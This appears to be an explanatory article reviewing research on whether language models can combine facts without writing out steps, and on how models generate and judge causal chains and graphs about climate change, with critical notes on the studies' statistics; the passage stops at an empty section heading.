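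In 2023 Press and colleagues coined the term "compositionality gap" for the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong despite knowing both facts. They found that the gap did not shrink as models grew, because larger models improved faster at recalling single facts than at combining them.

One explanation lies in how a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, processes text. It consists of a stack of layers, 32 of them in the model Llama 3 8B. Each token's hidden state passes through the stack once, from bottom to top, and every layer adds something to it. Earlier research suggests that a given fact sits mostly in a few neighbouring layers. The Stevie Wonder prompt could then work like this:

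1. The lowest layers combine the words "the singer of 'Superstition'" into a single description.
2. A layer that holds the fact about the song adds "Stevie Wonder" to the hidden state.
3. A higher layer, which holds the fact about his mother, reads "Stevie Wonder" there and adds "Lula".
4. The top layers turn this into the next word.

This works only if the fact about the song is stored in an earlier layer than the fact about the mother. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) describes what happens when the order is reversed. If the song is in layer 20 and the mother in layer 10, the hidden state has already passed layer 10 by the time layer 20 produces "Stevie Wonder". The model then can't use the fact about his mother, even though it would answer a question about either fact alone.

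Writing the name down solves this, because the next pass starts again at the bottom layer with "Stevie Wonder" in its input.

The explanation also implies that if facts sat in random layers, a model should get at least half of the questions right. Half of all pairs would happen to be in the right order, and the model may store some facts in more than one place, which could raise the share further. The experiments below contradict this prediction. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) also questions the underlying assumption that the hops line up neatly with the layers.

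### Looking for each lookup inside the model

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence of both lookups in three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "mother of song's singer".

The researchers tested whether the model had identified the singer of "Superstition" by comparing the prompt with an identical one about "Thriller". They treated the hidden state in a middle layer as if it had come from the last layer, and checked whether the first token of "Stevie Wonder" was more probable with "Superstition" than with "Thriller".

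To test whether the model used the singer to find his mother, they shifted the hidden state in the direction that made "Stevie Wonder" stronger. If the model was using him, its predictions should have moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The table shows how often each effect appeared, in the layer where it was most common.

| | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
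| Changing the song brought the bridge entity to mind | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
| Strengthening the bridge entity moved the prediction the right way | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. The larger models were better at finding the bridge entity but no better at using it, which might explain why Press and colleagues did not see the gap narrow. Later in 2024, Biran and colleagues similarly reported that a model often identified the bridge entity correctly, but its higher layers then failed to use it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes this as a disconnect between forming a representation and reasoning with it.

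The averages combine very different results. In the 70B model, up to 12 of the 52 types of prompt showed strong evidence of both lookups, and others showed almost none. The measure is also crude, since a tiny movement in the right direction counts as much as a big one. Yang and colleagues think their figures may be too low, because they looked at one layer at a time and could have missed reasoning spread over several.

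### Invented facts

Another drawback of real facts is that a model might answer from memory without combining them. Some web page probably mentions "Superstition", Stevie Wonder and his mother together, and the model may have been trained on that page. To avoid this, Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" (a fictional city), each in 30 different wordings. They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born.

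The training data included 450 such trios along with their combined questions and answers, to teach the models the skill. For another 243 trios, it included only the separate facts, and the researchers saved the combined questions for the test.

The models learned the separate facts perfectly. They also did well on new questions that combined those facts when they could write out the steps, but all four performed at chance when they had to answer immediately. Llama and Qwen assigned the correct answers about the same probability as answers randomly shuffled from other questions.

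That counts against the layer-order explanation, which predicts about 50%. Balesni and colleagues tested it more directly by forcing the facts into the right order. They trained Llama's layers 0 to 12 on the marriages with the other layers frozen, then layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces. The model still failed, and it also failed when they trained it to represent the spouse in its middle layers. A wrong order may still cause some failures, but putting the facts in the right order wasn't enough to fix them.

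The researchers suggest a different bottleneck. Learning that Russ is married to Hay teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, while learning where Hay was born teaches it to respond to "Hay" as an input. The model may represent these as two different patterns of numbers, so finding one doesn't trigger the other. Writing "Hay" down turns the output into an input. This is a guess, but it would explain why the layer experiment failed.

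Llama 3 8B did better when the two facts had always appeared in the same training document, or when both facts were in the prompt, mixed in with facts about ten other trios. In both cases, it got some of the combined questions right.

The shared-document result may not involve much reasoning. Balesni and colleagues suggest that if "Russ" and "Showing" repeatedly appear in the same document, the model could learn to link them directly, without using Hay. When both facts are in the prompt, the model can read them there instead of recalling them.

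The best evidence of real latent reasoning came from combining invented and real facts. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model had never seen the person and the creator together, so it couldn't have memorised the answer. Across 17 sets of such facts, it was right about 20% of the time without writing out its steps. It knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it answered correctly in roughly three in ten of the cases where it knew both facts.

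Balesni and colleagues can't explain why a mixed pair works and an invented pair doesn't. The mixed case is probably closest of these to reading an argument or a student's answer, where the text supplies one fact and the reader has to add another from background knowledge.

### Longer training and shortcuts

The models may just have needed more training. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Wang and colleagues kept training small transformers long after they had memorised their training examples. Models trained this way sometimes start to get new examples right quite late, which researchers call "grokking". These models did, and they learned to combine facts without writing out the steps.

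Balesni and colleagues doubt that this carries over to large models. Wang and colleagues' training went through the same data about 50 times, and each example was only three tokens long. The skill also broke down on examples unlike those in training. But Wang and colleagues found that the number of combined examples a model saw for each separate fact mattered, and Balesni and colleagues concede that their own training data may have had too few. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) similarly concludes from several earlier studies that a model has to practise on questions that combine facts, as well as know the facts themselves.

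A correct answer doesn't prove that the model worked through the unstated steps. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025), Lin and colleagues studied arithmetic because numbers are easy to vary, and because names that often appear together in training text can inflate scores on factual questions. But arithmetic has shortcuts too. If a problem states that *a* = 3 + 4, *b* = *a* + 2 and *c* = *b* + 5, and asks for *c*, a model can get the correct answer, 14, by adding up all the numbers without working out *a* or *b*. If the second equation is changed to *b* = 9 − *a*, the same method gives 21, but the correct answer is 7. Lin and colleagues concluded that latent reasoning in transformers works through shortcuts.

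That seems too strong as a general rule, given the Scala result. Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 and, according to Balesni and colleagues, found genuine two-hop pathways alongside shortcut ones.

### What newer models can do

All these experiments used models that are now old or small. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested more recent models with factual questions designed to be hard to memorise or guess. One example is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86 and element 86 is radon, but few people would have had a reason to write those two facts down together. A model that always gave the most likely answer would score below 5%.

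| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. The Gemini scores are a little less certain than the others because users can't turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt had to get it to answer immediately, and marked a response wrong if the service returned any reasoning with it. There is a small chance that Gemini sometimes reasoned in text without the service reporting it.

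For the Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro scores, Greenblatt also added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. The numbers contain no information about the answer but give the model more tokens to process. Adding them raised Gemini's score from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions.

It's hard to see how extra tokens could fix a wrong layer order. In an ordinary transformer, a layer can use earlier tokens only as they were when they reached that layer, so adding tokens doesn't let anything found in layer 20 reach layer 10. Extra tokens may help by giving the model more chances to recall each fact. How well the model knows the facts does matter. When Greenblatt switched to more familiar ones, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%.

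Greenblatt also found that models do better when they can look up each fact independently. In 2023 Leo Gao had expected language models to keep struggling to combine facts without written steps, and had proposed two test questions. One asks for the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which the mathematician Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both got it right 128 times out of 128. The harder one asks which element's atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead). Here the model has to do the sum before it can look up the element. Gemini got it right 80% of the time with the extra tokens, and Opus 4.5 never did.

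By September 2026 the limit had moved again. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026), wrote 24 new prompts for two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra, and told them to give the answer immediately. Several of the prompts are versions of one question. It starts from a city whose airport is named after an inventor, and asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The versions differ in how they identify the city:

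| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the last national capital on the way down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each row adds a step at the beginning. By Subramani's rough summary, Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol can manage two or three. Each model made 540 attempts, and OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens for any of them.

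This was an informal test with few prompts, and the lower scores may be partly due to luck. Most surnames have between four and eight letters, so a model that failed partway through and guessed a length would sometimes name the right element. However, luck can't explain Astra's scores of 100% and 70%, and Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts.

A larger comparison supports the same conclusion. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks, using prompts and output restrictions that stop the models from writing any steps before they answer. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) adds results for Astra. On chained lookups of up to ten hops, GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Astra 100%. On causal reasoning questions, they scored 44% and 100%. Astra still did badly on some puzzles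 without writing anything down, scoring 31% on sudoku and 24% on crosswords.

The same post estimates that Astra can, without written steps, answer half of the questions that take a person between 8 minutes and an hour. For GPT-5.5 the figure was about 3 minutes. The upper end of the Astra range is uncertain because Astra had perfect or near-perfect scores on so many of the tests that the researchers added ten imaginary harder ones and assumed it would score zero on all of them.

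Nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain why Astra is so much better at this. One theory is that it is a looped transformer, which runs a hidden state through the same layers more than once. Looping would avoid the layer-order problem, because a name found in layer 20 on the first pass could reach layer 10 on the second. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) argues that looped models in general have this advantage, because knowledge in an ordinary transformer is tied to particular layers, and repeating the layers lets the model use that knowledge more flexibly. Subramani finds looping a plausible explanation for Astra's results.

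But the description of Astra's design comes from press reports. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, warns that the reporter may have misunderstood the method or meant a different one. Raschka also notes that a bigger ordinary model would get a similar benefit, because it also does more computation before each token.

Smaller models have not caught up. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models of up to 8 billion parameters trained from scratch on up to a trillion tokens. The researchers tested them on about the simplest possible two-hop question. The prompt gave three people's birth years, stated that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked when one of the second three was born. Guessing among the three years would give 33% accuracy. Only the largest ordinary transformers reached about 50%, and they lost most of that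 advantage over guessing when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

Language models in 2023 mostly couldn't combine two facts without writing them down, but the best models of late 2026 can. The small, cheap models that some people use to process text in bulk may still be unable to.

### What writing the steps down doesn't fix

The difficulty models have with reasoning through unwritten steps largely disappears when they can write the steps out, which most users have no reason to forbid. Balesni and colleagues trained models on invented marriages and birthplaces, and the models did well when they could write the spouse's name before giving the city where the spouse was born.

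On StrategyQA, writing out a chain of thought took longer to show a benefit. Katz and colleagues cite early experiments in which it brought no improvement for GPT-3 or Google's LaMDA, but did help PaLM, a much larger Google model. A possible reason is that two-hop questions state which steps to write, while StrategyQA questions don't. "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition'" includes both lookups and their order, so it is explicit by Geva and colleagues' rule of thumb. To answer "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", a model has to work out that it should write down dates, which the question doesn't mention.

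The same is true of the tests that Astra did so well on. Their questions are long and contorted because they spell out every step. Astra's scores show that it can carry out a long series of instructions without writing out its work, but we can learn little from them about whether it would think of a step that nobody had mentioned.

StrategyQA questions don't state the reasoning steps, but they still prompt a model to look for them, which most texts don't. When asked whether Aristotle used a laptop, a reasoning model will probably arrive at the relevant dates as it looks for an answer. A student's sentence such as "there is more CO2, so plants grow more" contains no question to answer, so a model can write several hundred words of reasoning about its grammar and style without considering how the CO2 makes the plants grow.

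## Generating the steps between a cause and its effect

A model that passes over the gap in "there is more CO2, so plants grow more" may still be able to fill it on request. Allein and colleagues tested this with nine models, giving each a cause and an effect and asking for the events in between. They call the task implicit causal chain discovery. The model receives a cause *E_c* and an effect *E_f*, and returns one or more chains of this form:

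*E_c → E₁ → E₂ → … → E_M → E_f*

The prompt leaves the number and length of the chains up to the model. It calls for "all possible causal chains" and includes no option to answer that there are none, so a model will tend to produce a mechanism even for a false claim.

The 276 cause-effect pairs came from arguments about climate change involving both believers and sceptics, with 95 pairs from Reddit and 181 from X. Argumentation researchers had picked out the causal claims and reworded them as short noun phrases. For example, one X user blamed deforestation for so much nutrient loss in the soil that only eucalyptus will grow there. The researchers turned this into two pairs, "deforestation → nutrient loss in the soils" and "nutrient loss in the soils → monoculture". The models received the pairs without the posts.

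Six of the models were general-purpose ones: GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 Nemotron, Mistral Nemo, Mixtral and Phi-4-mini. The other three, o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek R1, were reasoning models. All nine date from 2024 or early 2025. Between them they wrote about 17,000 chains containing about 87,000 links. (The totals in the study's text are slightly lower, apparently because they leave out o1's chains for the Reddit pairs.)

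The models differed a lot in how much they wrote, but reasoning models did not consistently write more or longer chains. On average, o1 gave about nine chains per pair and Mistral Nemo about four. Llama 3.1 Nemotron gave 173 chains for one pair, and Phi-4-mini wrote one chain with 523 links. Most models tended to write shorter chains when they wrote more of them for a pair.

### Four questions about each link

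One of the models' routes from excess CO2 to more plant biomass goes through global warming and melting permafrost. To check chains like this, Allein and colleagues cut them into links and asked the model that had written them about each link separately. For the link from global warming to melting permafrost, the questions would be:

| | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Original link | Does global warming cause melting permafrost? | Is melting permafrost caused by global warming? |
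| Reversed link | Does melting permafrost cause global warming? | Is global warming caused by melting permafrost? |

The model had to answer "yes" or "no" and nothing else.

The models answered yes for most of their original links, with little difference between reasoning models and others. This is a weak test, because a model that always answered yes would pass it. The models also answered yes for about half of the reversed links, which Allein and colleagues interpret as a sign of difficulty with the direction of causation.

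The passive questions were meant to test whether models treat whichever event comes first as the cause, a shortcut they might learn because texts usually mention a cause before its effect. Changing a question from active to passive swaps the order of the events but keeps the meaning, so a model that correctly infers the link should give the same answer. The researchers measured disagreement between the two wordings on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that no answers changed. Disagreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.24 for original links and from 0.25 to 0.51 for reversed ones.

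Allein and colleagues concluded that the models' judgements come mainly from "associative pattern matching" rather than causal reasoning. That is, the judgements reflect which events tend to appear together in text, and in which order, not whether one causes the other.

### Do the answers show pattern matching?

The main problem with the reversal test is that it counts a correct yes as a mistake when two things cause each other. Global warming melts permafrost, and melting permafrost causes global warming by releasing CO2 and methane, so yes is the right answer in both directions.

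Allein and colleagues acknowledge that a reversed causal link can also be true. In one of their examples, melting ice leaves a darker surface that absorbs more sunlight, which causes more warming and more melting. In another, pollution harms trees, and the loss of trees leads to soil erosion that pollutes water. "Pollution" refers to air in the first half and to water in the second, and a model given only the words "pollution" and "harm to trees" can't determine which kind is meant. The researchers did not determine how many of the reversed links were true, so the number of yes answers that were errors is unknown.

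The results also don't fit a model that relies on association alone. Such a model would give the same answer when a link was reversed, but these models said yes to most of the original links and to only about half of the reversed ones. It would have helped to ask about unrelated events too, such as whether landfill waste causes animals to breed at the wrong time of year. A model that said yes to many of those would probably be biased toward answering yes.

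The rewording test looks stronger, because a link can't be true in the active and false in the passive. But the gap between original and reversed links may be smaller than it looks. Suppose a model says yes to 90% of original links in both wordings. Even if it answered at random, only 18% of its answers would change. If it says yes to 50% of reversed links, random answers would change 50% of the time. Kappa corrects for this. Taking the lowest figure in each range as the share of answers that changed:

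- original links: (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.50
- reversed links: (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50

On these assumptions, the model would be equally consistent on both kinds of link. But a kappa of 0.50 is still poor for two questions that mean the same thing, so the models' answers seem to have been unstable.

It's less clear why. The researchers ran each test once, so they can't say how many answers would have changed if they had asked the same question twice. The two wordings may also differ slightly in meaning. Anyone who knows about the feedback would probably say yes to "Does melting permafrost cause global warming?" But "Is global warming caused by melting permafrost?" sounds more like a question about the main cause, so "no, mostly by burning fossil fuels" is a sensible reply.

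The measures also don't show whether answers changed from yes to no or from no to yes. A model that treats the event mentioned first as the cause should answer yes less often when an original link is put in the passive, and more often when a reversed link is put in the passive. Random inconsistency would change answers in both directions. The disagreement scores would look the same in either case, so they can't show that the models used order of mention as a shortcut.

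Other studies do support the general suspicion. In *CLEAR-3K*, Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar gave 21 models, with up to 72 billion parameters, 3,008 pairs of statements and asked whether one explained the other. The models often mistook similarity of meaning for a causal explanation. *CausalityCheck* (2026) tested 18 models and found that they still misidentified causal chains in complex problems. People disagree about what counts as "genuine" causal reasoning, but confusing "related to" with "explains" is a mistake on any definition.

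The best current models may not show the instability that Allein and colleagues found. GPT-6 Astra, for example, got a perfect score on causal reasoning questions. But those questions were different from the ones Allein and colleagues used, so a high score on them doesn't guarantee consistent answers to theirs.

### What human judges made of the chains

A chain can also be judged as a whole. Allein and colleagues counted a chain as intact if the model's answer was yes for every original link and no for every reversed link. Under this rule, a chain with one true feedback loop fails even if the model answers every question correctly. The rule is also very strict for long chains. If a model's answers to reversed links are yes half the time at random, a chain with four links has at most a 1 in 16 chance of passing.

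The models judged their own chains and each other's. GPT-4o and the reasoning models produced larger shares of intact chains than the rest, and the researchers considered o1 the best overall. They then chose 36 of o1's chains for people to judge. For each of 18 pairs, they took the chain that the models most agreed was intact and the one that the models most agreed was broken.

The judges were ten master's and PhD students from a communication faculty, described in the study as argumentation experts. Four of them rated each chain without knowing that a language model had written it. By majority vote, they judged 27 of the 36 chains causally intact and 24 logically coherent.

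The students' verdicts differed from the models' on half of the chains, about as often as coin tosses would have. The models had accepted one chain in each pair and rejected the other, so the students must have accepted about as many of the chains the models rejected as of the chains the models accepted.

The students hardly agreed with one another either, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the models are bad judges. The students' kappa (a version for more than two raters) was 0.084 for whether a chain was intact and 0.035 for whether it was coherent. Such low agreement also weakens the finding that they upheld 27 chains. If each student had said yes to 70% of the chains at random, at least three of the four would have said yes to about 65% of the chains, and they would have tied on another 26%. The students actually upheld 75%.

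One of the disputed chains shows how hard the job is. It explains how climate change puts species at risk of extinction:

climate change → ocean acidification → death of shell-forming organisms → disruption of marine food webs → collapse of fish populations → species at risk of extinction

All four students upheld this chain, but only one model did. Its first link is doubtful because oceans become more acidic mainly by absorbing CO2 from the air, so acidification is better described as another effect of CO2 emissions than as an effect of climate change. The other models may have rejected the chain for this reason, or they may have accepted one of its reversed links. The chain sounds convincing, and the students, who had no special training in climate science, could easily have missed the problem.

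A causal chain can be misleading even when every link is sound, and checking the links one at a time can't detect this. Allein and colleagues give the example of a chain from cold to narrowed blood vessels, higher blood pressure, stroke and death. Each event can cause the next, but the rise in blood pressure from a chilly walk is usually far too small to cause a stroke.

### From chains to graphs

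Several chains between the same two events often share some of their steps. Two of the routes from CO2 to plant biomass start with global warming and then separate, one going through permafrost and the other through rainfall, before they meet again at plant growth. Allein and Moens combined such chains into a graph, in which each event appears once and arrows show what causes what. In 2026 they compared three ways of building these graphs for the same 276 pairs:

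1. Ask a model for the whole graph at once.
2. Ask a model for all the chains, as in the first study, and merge them.
3. Build the graph step by step, with the model suggesting one event at a time.

The third method uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play board games. The program starts at the cause and has the model suggest three possible next events. From each of these, the model continues until it reaches the effect or has added eight events. The program records a 1 if the chain reached the effect and a 0 if it didn't. It then uses these results to decide where to add more events, by choosing the branch with the highest score:

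score = (successes / visits) + 2 × √(ln(visits to the previous event) / visits)

The first part favours branches that have worked before, and the second favours branches the program has hardly explored. Suppose the program has visited an event ten times. It followed one branch six times, with five successes, and another branch twice, with one success. The first branch scores 0.83 + 1.24 = 2.07, and the second scores 0.50 + 2.15 = 2.65. The program therefore tries the second branch next, despite its lower success rate.

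A chain scores 1 if it reaches the effect, whether or not its steps are true. Allein and Moens considered rewarding correct steps, but that would have required a complete list of true causal relations, which doesn't exist.

To prevent loops, the program also stops the model from reusing words that are already in the chain. This can block good chains. For example, one of the CO2 routes from the first study includes both "increased precipitation" and "increased plant growth", and the rule would forbid the second "increased".

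Allein and Moens also combined models, hoping that each would add knowledge the others lacked. They either merged the finished graphs of three or nine models, or picked a model at random to generate each next event.

They compared the graphs by the length of the longest path from one event to another and by density, the share of possible arrows that a graph contains. They concluded that merged chains gave sparse graphs with fairly long paths, while the other two methods gave denser graphs that suggested more exploration. The results for individual models on the pairs from X point to a different explanation:

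| Method | Model | Longest path, in links | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph at once | GPT-4o-mini | 6.50 | 0.12 |
| | Falcon3 7B | 3.03 | 0.31 |
| | Qwen2 7B | 1.05 | 0.45 |
| Merged chains | GPT-4o | 5.05 | 0.09 |
| | Nine models pooled | 10.41 | 0.01 |
| Step by step, 10 rounds | GPT-4o-mini | 7.51 | 0.09 |
| | Falcon3 7B | 2.19 | 0.35 |
| | Qwen2 7B | 2.95 | 0.32 |

The high densities come from the two small models, Falcon3 and Qwen2, and they are a bad sign. A graph containing only an arrow from the cause to the effect is very dense, because only one other arrow is possible. When asked for a whole graph, Qwen2 produced a longest path of about one link, so most of its graphs failed the task by having no event between the cause and the effect. Among the OpenAI models, the densities are similar for all three methods, and merged chains have the shortest paths. The choice of model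 seems to matter more than the choice of method.

Pooling the chains of nine models has a clearer trade-off. It gave much larger graphs with longer paths, but 30% of the graphs for the X pairs contained a loop, compared with 2% for single models. Allein and Moens count loops as faults because they want a kind of graph that doesn't allow loops. In the climate, however, warming and melting permafrost do form a loop.

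### Checking the links against UN reports

The first study had no independent record of which links were true. Allein and Moens built one, a database drawn from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. They started with 653 cause-effect pairs that two annotators had extracted from 170 statements for the paper *ClimateCause*, by Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues. Where the pairs included both "A causes B" and "B causes C", they added "A causes C". This brought the total to 1,560 pairs, but it may also have introduced some misleading ones, such as "cold causes stroke".

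The table shows the results for the pairs from X. A link was checkable if both of its events matched events in the database and the database had a path between them.

| Method | Links generated | Links checkable | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph at once, one model | 1,744 | 20 | 100% |
| Merged chains, one model | 5,606 | 23 | 100% |
| Merged chains, three models | 20,442 | 181 | 97% |
| Merged chains, nine models | 76,812 | 545 | 95% |
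| Step by step, one model, 10 rounds | 4,521 | 56 | 84% |
| Step by step, random model each time, 10 rounds | 2,602 | 15 | 87% |

These high scores show only how often the models got the direction right when a causal connection existed, and random guessing would be right about half the time. A link counts as wrong only if the database has a path in the opposite direction. If a model links two unrelated events, the database will have no path between them, and the link is left out of the score.

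Even for the largest set of graphs, only 0.7% of the links could be checked against the database. The remaining links may be just as good, but they are probably less well known, since the IPCC's summaries of the science focus on major causes and effects.

The matching is also crude. The program compares events letter by letter and accepts a similarity of 0.75 or more. Allein and Moens point out that this misses paraphrases such as "heavy rainfall" and "intense precipitation". It can also match opposites. "Increase in rainfall" and "decrease in rainfall" share 18 of their 20 characters in the same order, which gives a similarity of 0.90. That exceeds even the stricter limit of 0.85 that the step-by-step method uses to treat two events as the same.

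Allein and Moens conclude that pooling models reduces accuracy less when the graphs are built from chains than when models write whole graphs at once. Possible reporting errors make the evidence for this shaky. For pooled whole graphs, the study gives identical figures for Reddit and X, including 1,423 links and seven checkable ones. This looks like a copying error, because a single model already had 1,744 links on X. Another row may be mislabelled. The study attributes the single-model results in its accuracy table to GPT-4o, but the 5,606 links for merged chains are exactly the number that DeepSeek R1 produced in the first study.

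The step-by-step method did not improve with more rounds. When Allein and Moens doubled the rounds from 10 to 20, accuracy on the Reddit pairs fell from 92% to 52%, though these figures are based on only 13 and 21 checkable links, respectively. They also tried 50 and 100 rounds during development and got no better graphs.

The researchers wanted to test whether the models found the key events that the IPCC reports place between a cause and its effect, but only four of the 276 pairs had such events in the database. The test would have directly measured how well models supply missing steps.

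## Finding causal chains in reports, news and stories

A model that is asked for the steps between a cause and an effect can draw on anything it knows. Finding the causal relations that a particular text conveys is a different job, because the answer has to fit that text. Allein and colleagues tested this in 2026 with *ClimateCause*, a dataset built from the IPCC's 2023 synthesis report. It has 75 statements, in which annotators marked 874 causal relations. (Allein and Moens give different counts, so they probably checked their generated graphs against another version.)

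Some of these relations are easy to overlook. The phrase "anthropogenic greenhouse gas emissions" contains the relation humans → greenhouse gas emissions, because "anthropogenic" means "caused by humans". CO2-FFI, which stands for carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuel combustion and from industrial processes, contains two relations. Other relations aren't expressed by any single word. One statement predicts that the sea will rise by 2 to 3 metres if warming stops at 1.5°C, and the reader has to infer that the warming causes the rise.

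These relations are implicit in a weaker sense than the step from CO2 to plant growth, because someone who knows what "anthropogenic" means doesn't have to supply an event the writer left out. The annotators also counted a relation as implicit whenever the word signalling it wasn't a standard causal verb, so relations signalled by "encourage" and "expose" qualified. Allein and colleagues don't give separate scores for the implicit relations, so their results show how well a model handles causal relations of all kinds in dense prose.

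The annotators also found the task hard. Two of them, with backgrounds in linguistics and argumentation but not in environmental science, first worked separately on 11 statements. They agreed perfectly on which statements contained any causation (a kappa of 1.0), but their agreement on which words signalled it was slightly worse than chance (a kappa of −0.075). Often only one of them spotted an implicit relation. Allein and colleagues attribute most of this disagreement to unfamiliar abbreviations and vague guidelines, and the annotators usually accepted each other's findings after discussion. The annotator who had found more relations then annotated the remaining 64 statements, and the other checked the results. This saves time, but a checker can easily miss a relation that the first annotator left out.

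### Chains in a graph and chains in a text

Allein and colleagues gave three tasks to GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025:

- **Direction.** Given a cause and an effect, decide whether they rise and fall together (a positive correlation) or move in opposite directions. The researchers removed words like "reduced" from the names of events, so the model saw "climate change" and "food security" and had to work out that the correlation is negative.
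- **Chain membership.** Decide whether an event belongs to a causal chain. One statement reports that warming has reduced food security and so hindered efforts to meet the UN's development goals, which puts food security in the middle of a chain.
- **Position.** Decide whether an event is at the start, middle or end of a chain, or in no chain.

For the two chain tasks, the model received either the annotators' graph, which lists every causal relation in the statement, or the statement and a list of its events. The researchers tried nine prompts for each version of each task.

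| Task | Average F1 | Range across prompts | Always answering "positive" or "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction, without the statement | 0.87 | 0.71–0.96 | 0.80 |
| Direction, with the statement | 0.86 | 0.73–0.98 | 0.80 |
| Membership, from the graph | 0.66 | 0.50–0.90 | 0.37 |
| Membership, from the text | 0.45 | 0.41–0.56 | 0.37 |
| Position, from the graph | 0.43 | 0.36–0.56 | – |
| Position, from the text | 0.30 | 0.22–0.42 | – |

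The last column isn't in the paper, but it follows from the paper's counts. Of the 512 events, 115 belong to chains. A model that answers "yes" every time therefore has a recall of 1 and a precision of 115/512, or about 0.225:

F1 = 2 × 0.225 × 1 / 1.225 ≈ 0.37

GPT-5.1 scored 0.45 at finding chain members in a text, which is not much better than the result of ignoring the text. Its 0.87 for direction is less impressive than it looks, because 581 of the 874 correlations are positive. The direction score is also weak evidence of reading ability, since the model did just as well without the statement.

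GPT-5.1's errors with the graph can't be failures to read implicit content, because the graph has none. If the graph lists "warming → food security" and "food security → progress on the goals", all three events belong to a chain. A model that gets this wrong has misapplied the definition of a chain or failed at a very short search.

The prompts explain much of the trouble. GPT-5.1 scored between 0.88 and 0.90 on the three prompts with an instruction to think step by step, but between 0.50 and 0.67 on the six that allowed only a "yes" or "no". The average of 0.66 describes neither group well. Allein and colleagues used the default settings, under which the model does no reasoning before it answers, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.1*. So when it had to reply with one word, it probably had to trace the chain by latent reasoning, without writing out the steps. A newer model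 such as GPT-6 Astra, which is far better at latent reasoning, might have no trouble with the one-word prompts.

Comparing similar prompts gives a fairer measure of how much harder the text is than the graph. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-5.1 averaged 0.89 from the graph and 0.47 from the text. With prompts that demanded an immediate answer and gave no examples, it averaged 0.55 from the graph and 0.43 from the text. Writing out the steps helped a lot when the relations were already listed, but little when the model had to find them first.

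The model's usual mistake with the text was to answer "yes" too often. With one of the simpler prompts, it put 393 of the 512 events in chains. Some of those answers may be better than the answer key. One statement attributes the loss of coastal wetlands to the combined effects of local human pressures, sea level rise, warming and extreme climate events. The annotators drew an arrow from each cause to the loss of wetlands but none between the causes. But warming raises the sea level, so a knowledgeable reader could well infer the chain warming → sea level rise → loss of wetlands. One of the prompts covered chains that the statement reported "either explicitly or implicitly".

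Other answers are harder to defend. A chain needs at least three events, but for 37 of 45 statements without a chain, GPT-5.1 put only one or two events in a chain under at least one of nine prompts. Allein and colleagues suggest that the model didn't fully understand what a chain is. The test design may also have contributed. They asked about each event separately, so the model couldn't check its answers against each other, and the nine prompts gave it nine chances to make this error on each statement.

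The position scores are hard to interpret because Allein and colleagues don't explain how they combined four possible answers into one F1. Their breakdown for the text version is clearer, with scores of 0.33 for events in the middle of a chain, 0.30 for the end and 0.27 for the start. GPT-5.1 rarely confused the start of a chain with its end, and most of its false positives were events that belonged to no chain. It therefore seems to have had little trouble with the direction of causation, the weakness the reversal test was meant to detect.

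### Familiar questions and fresh ones

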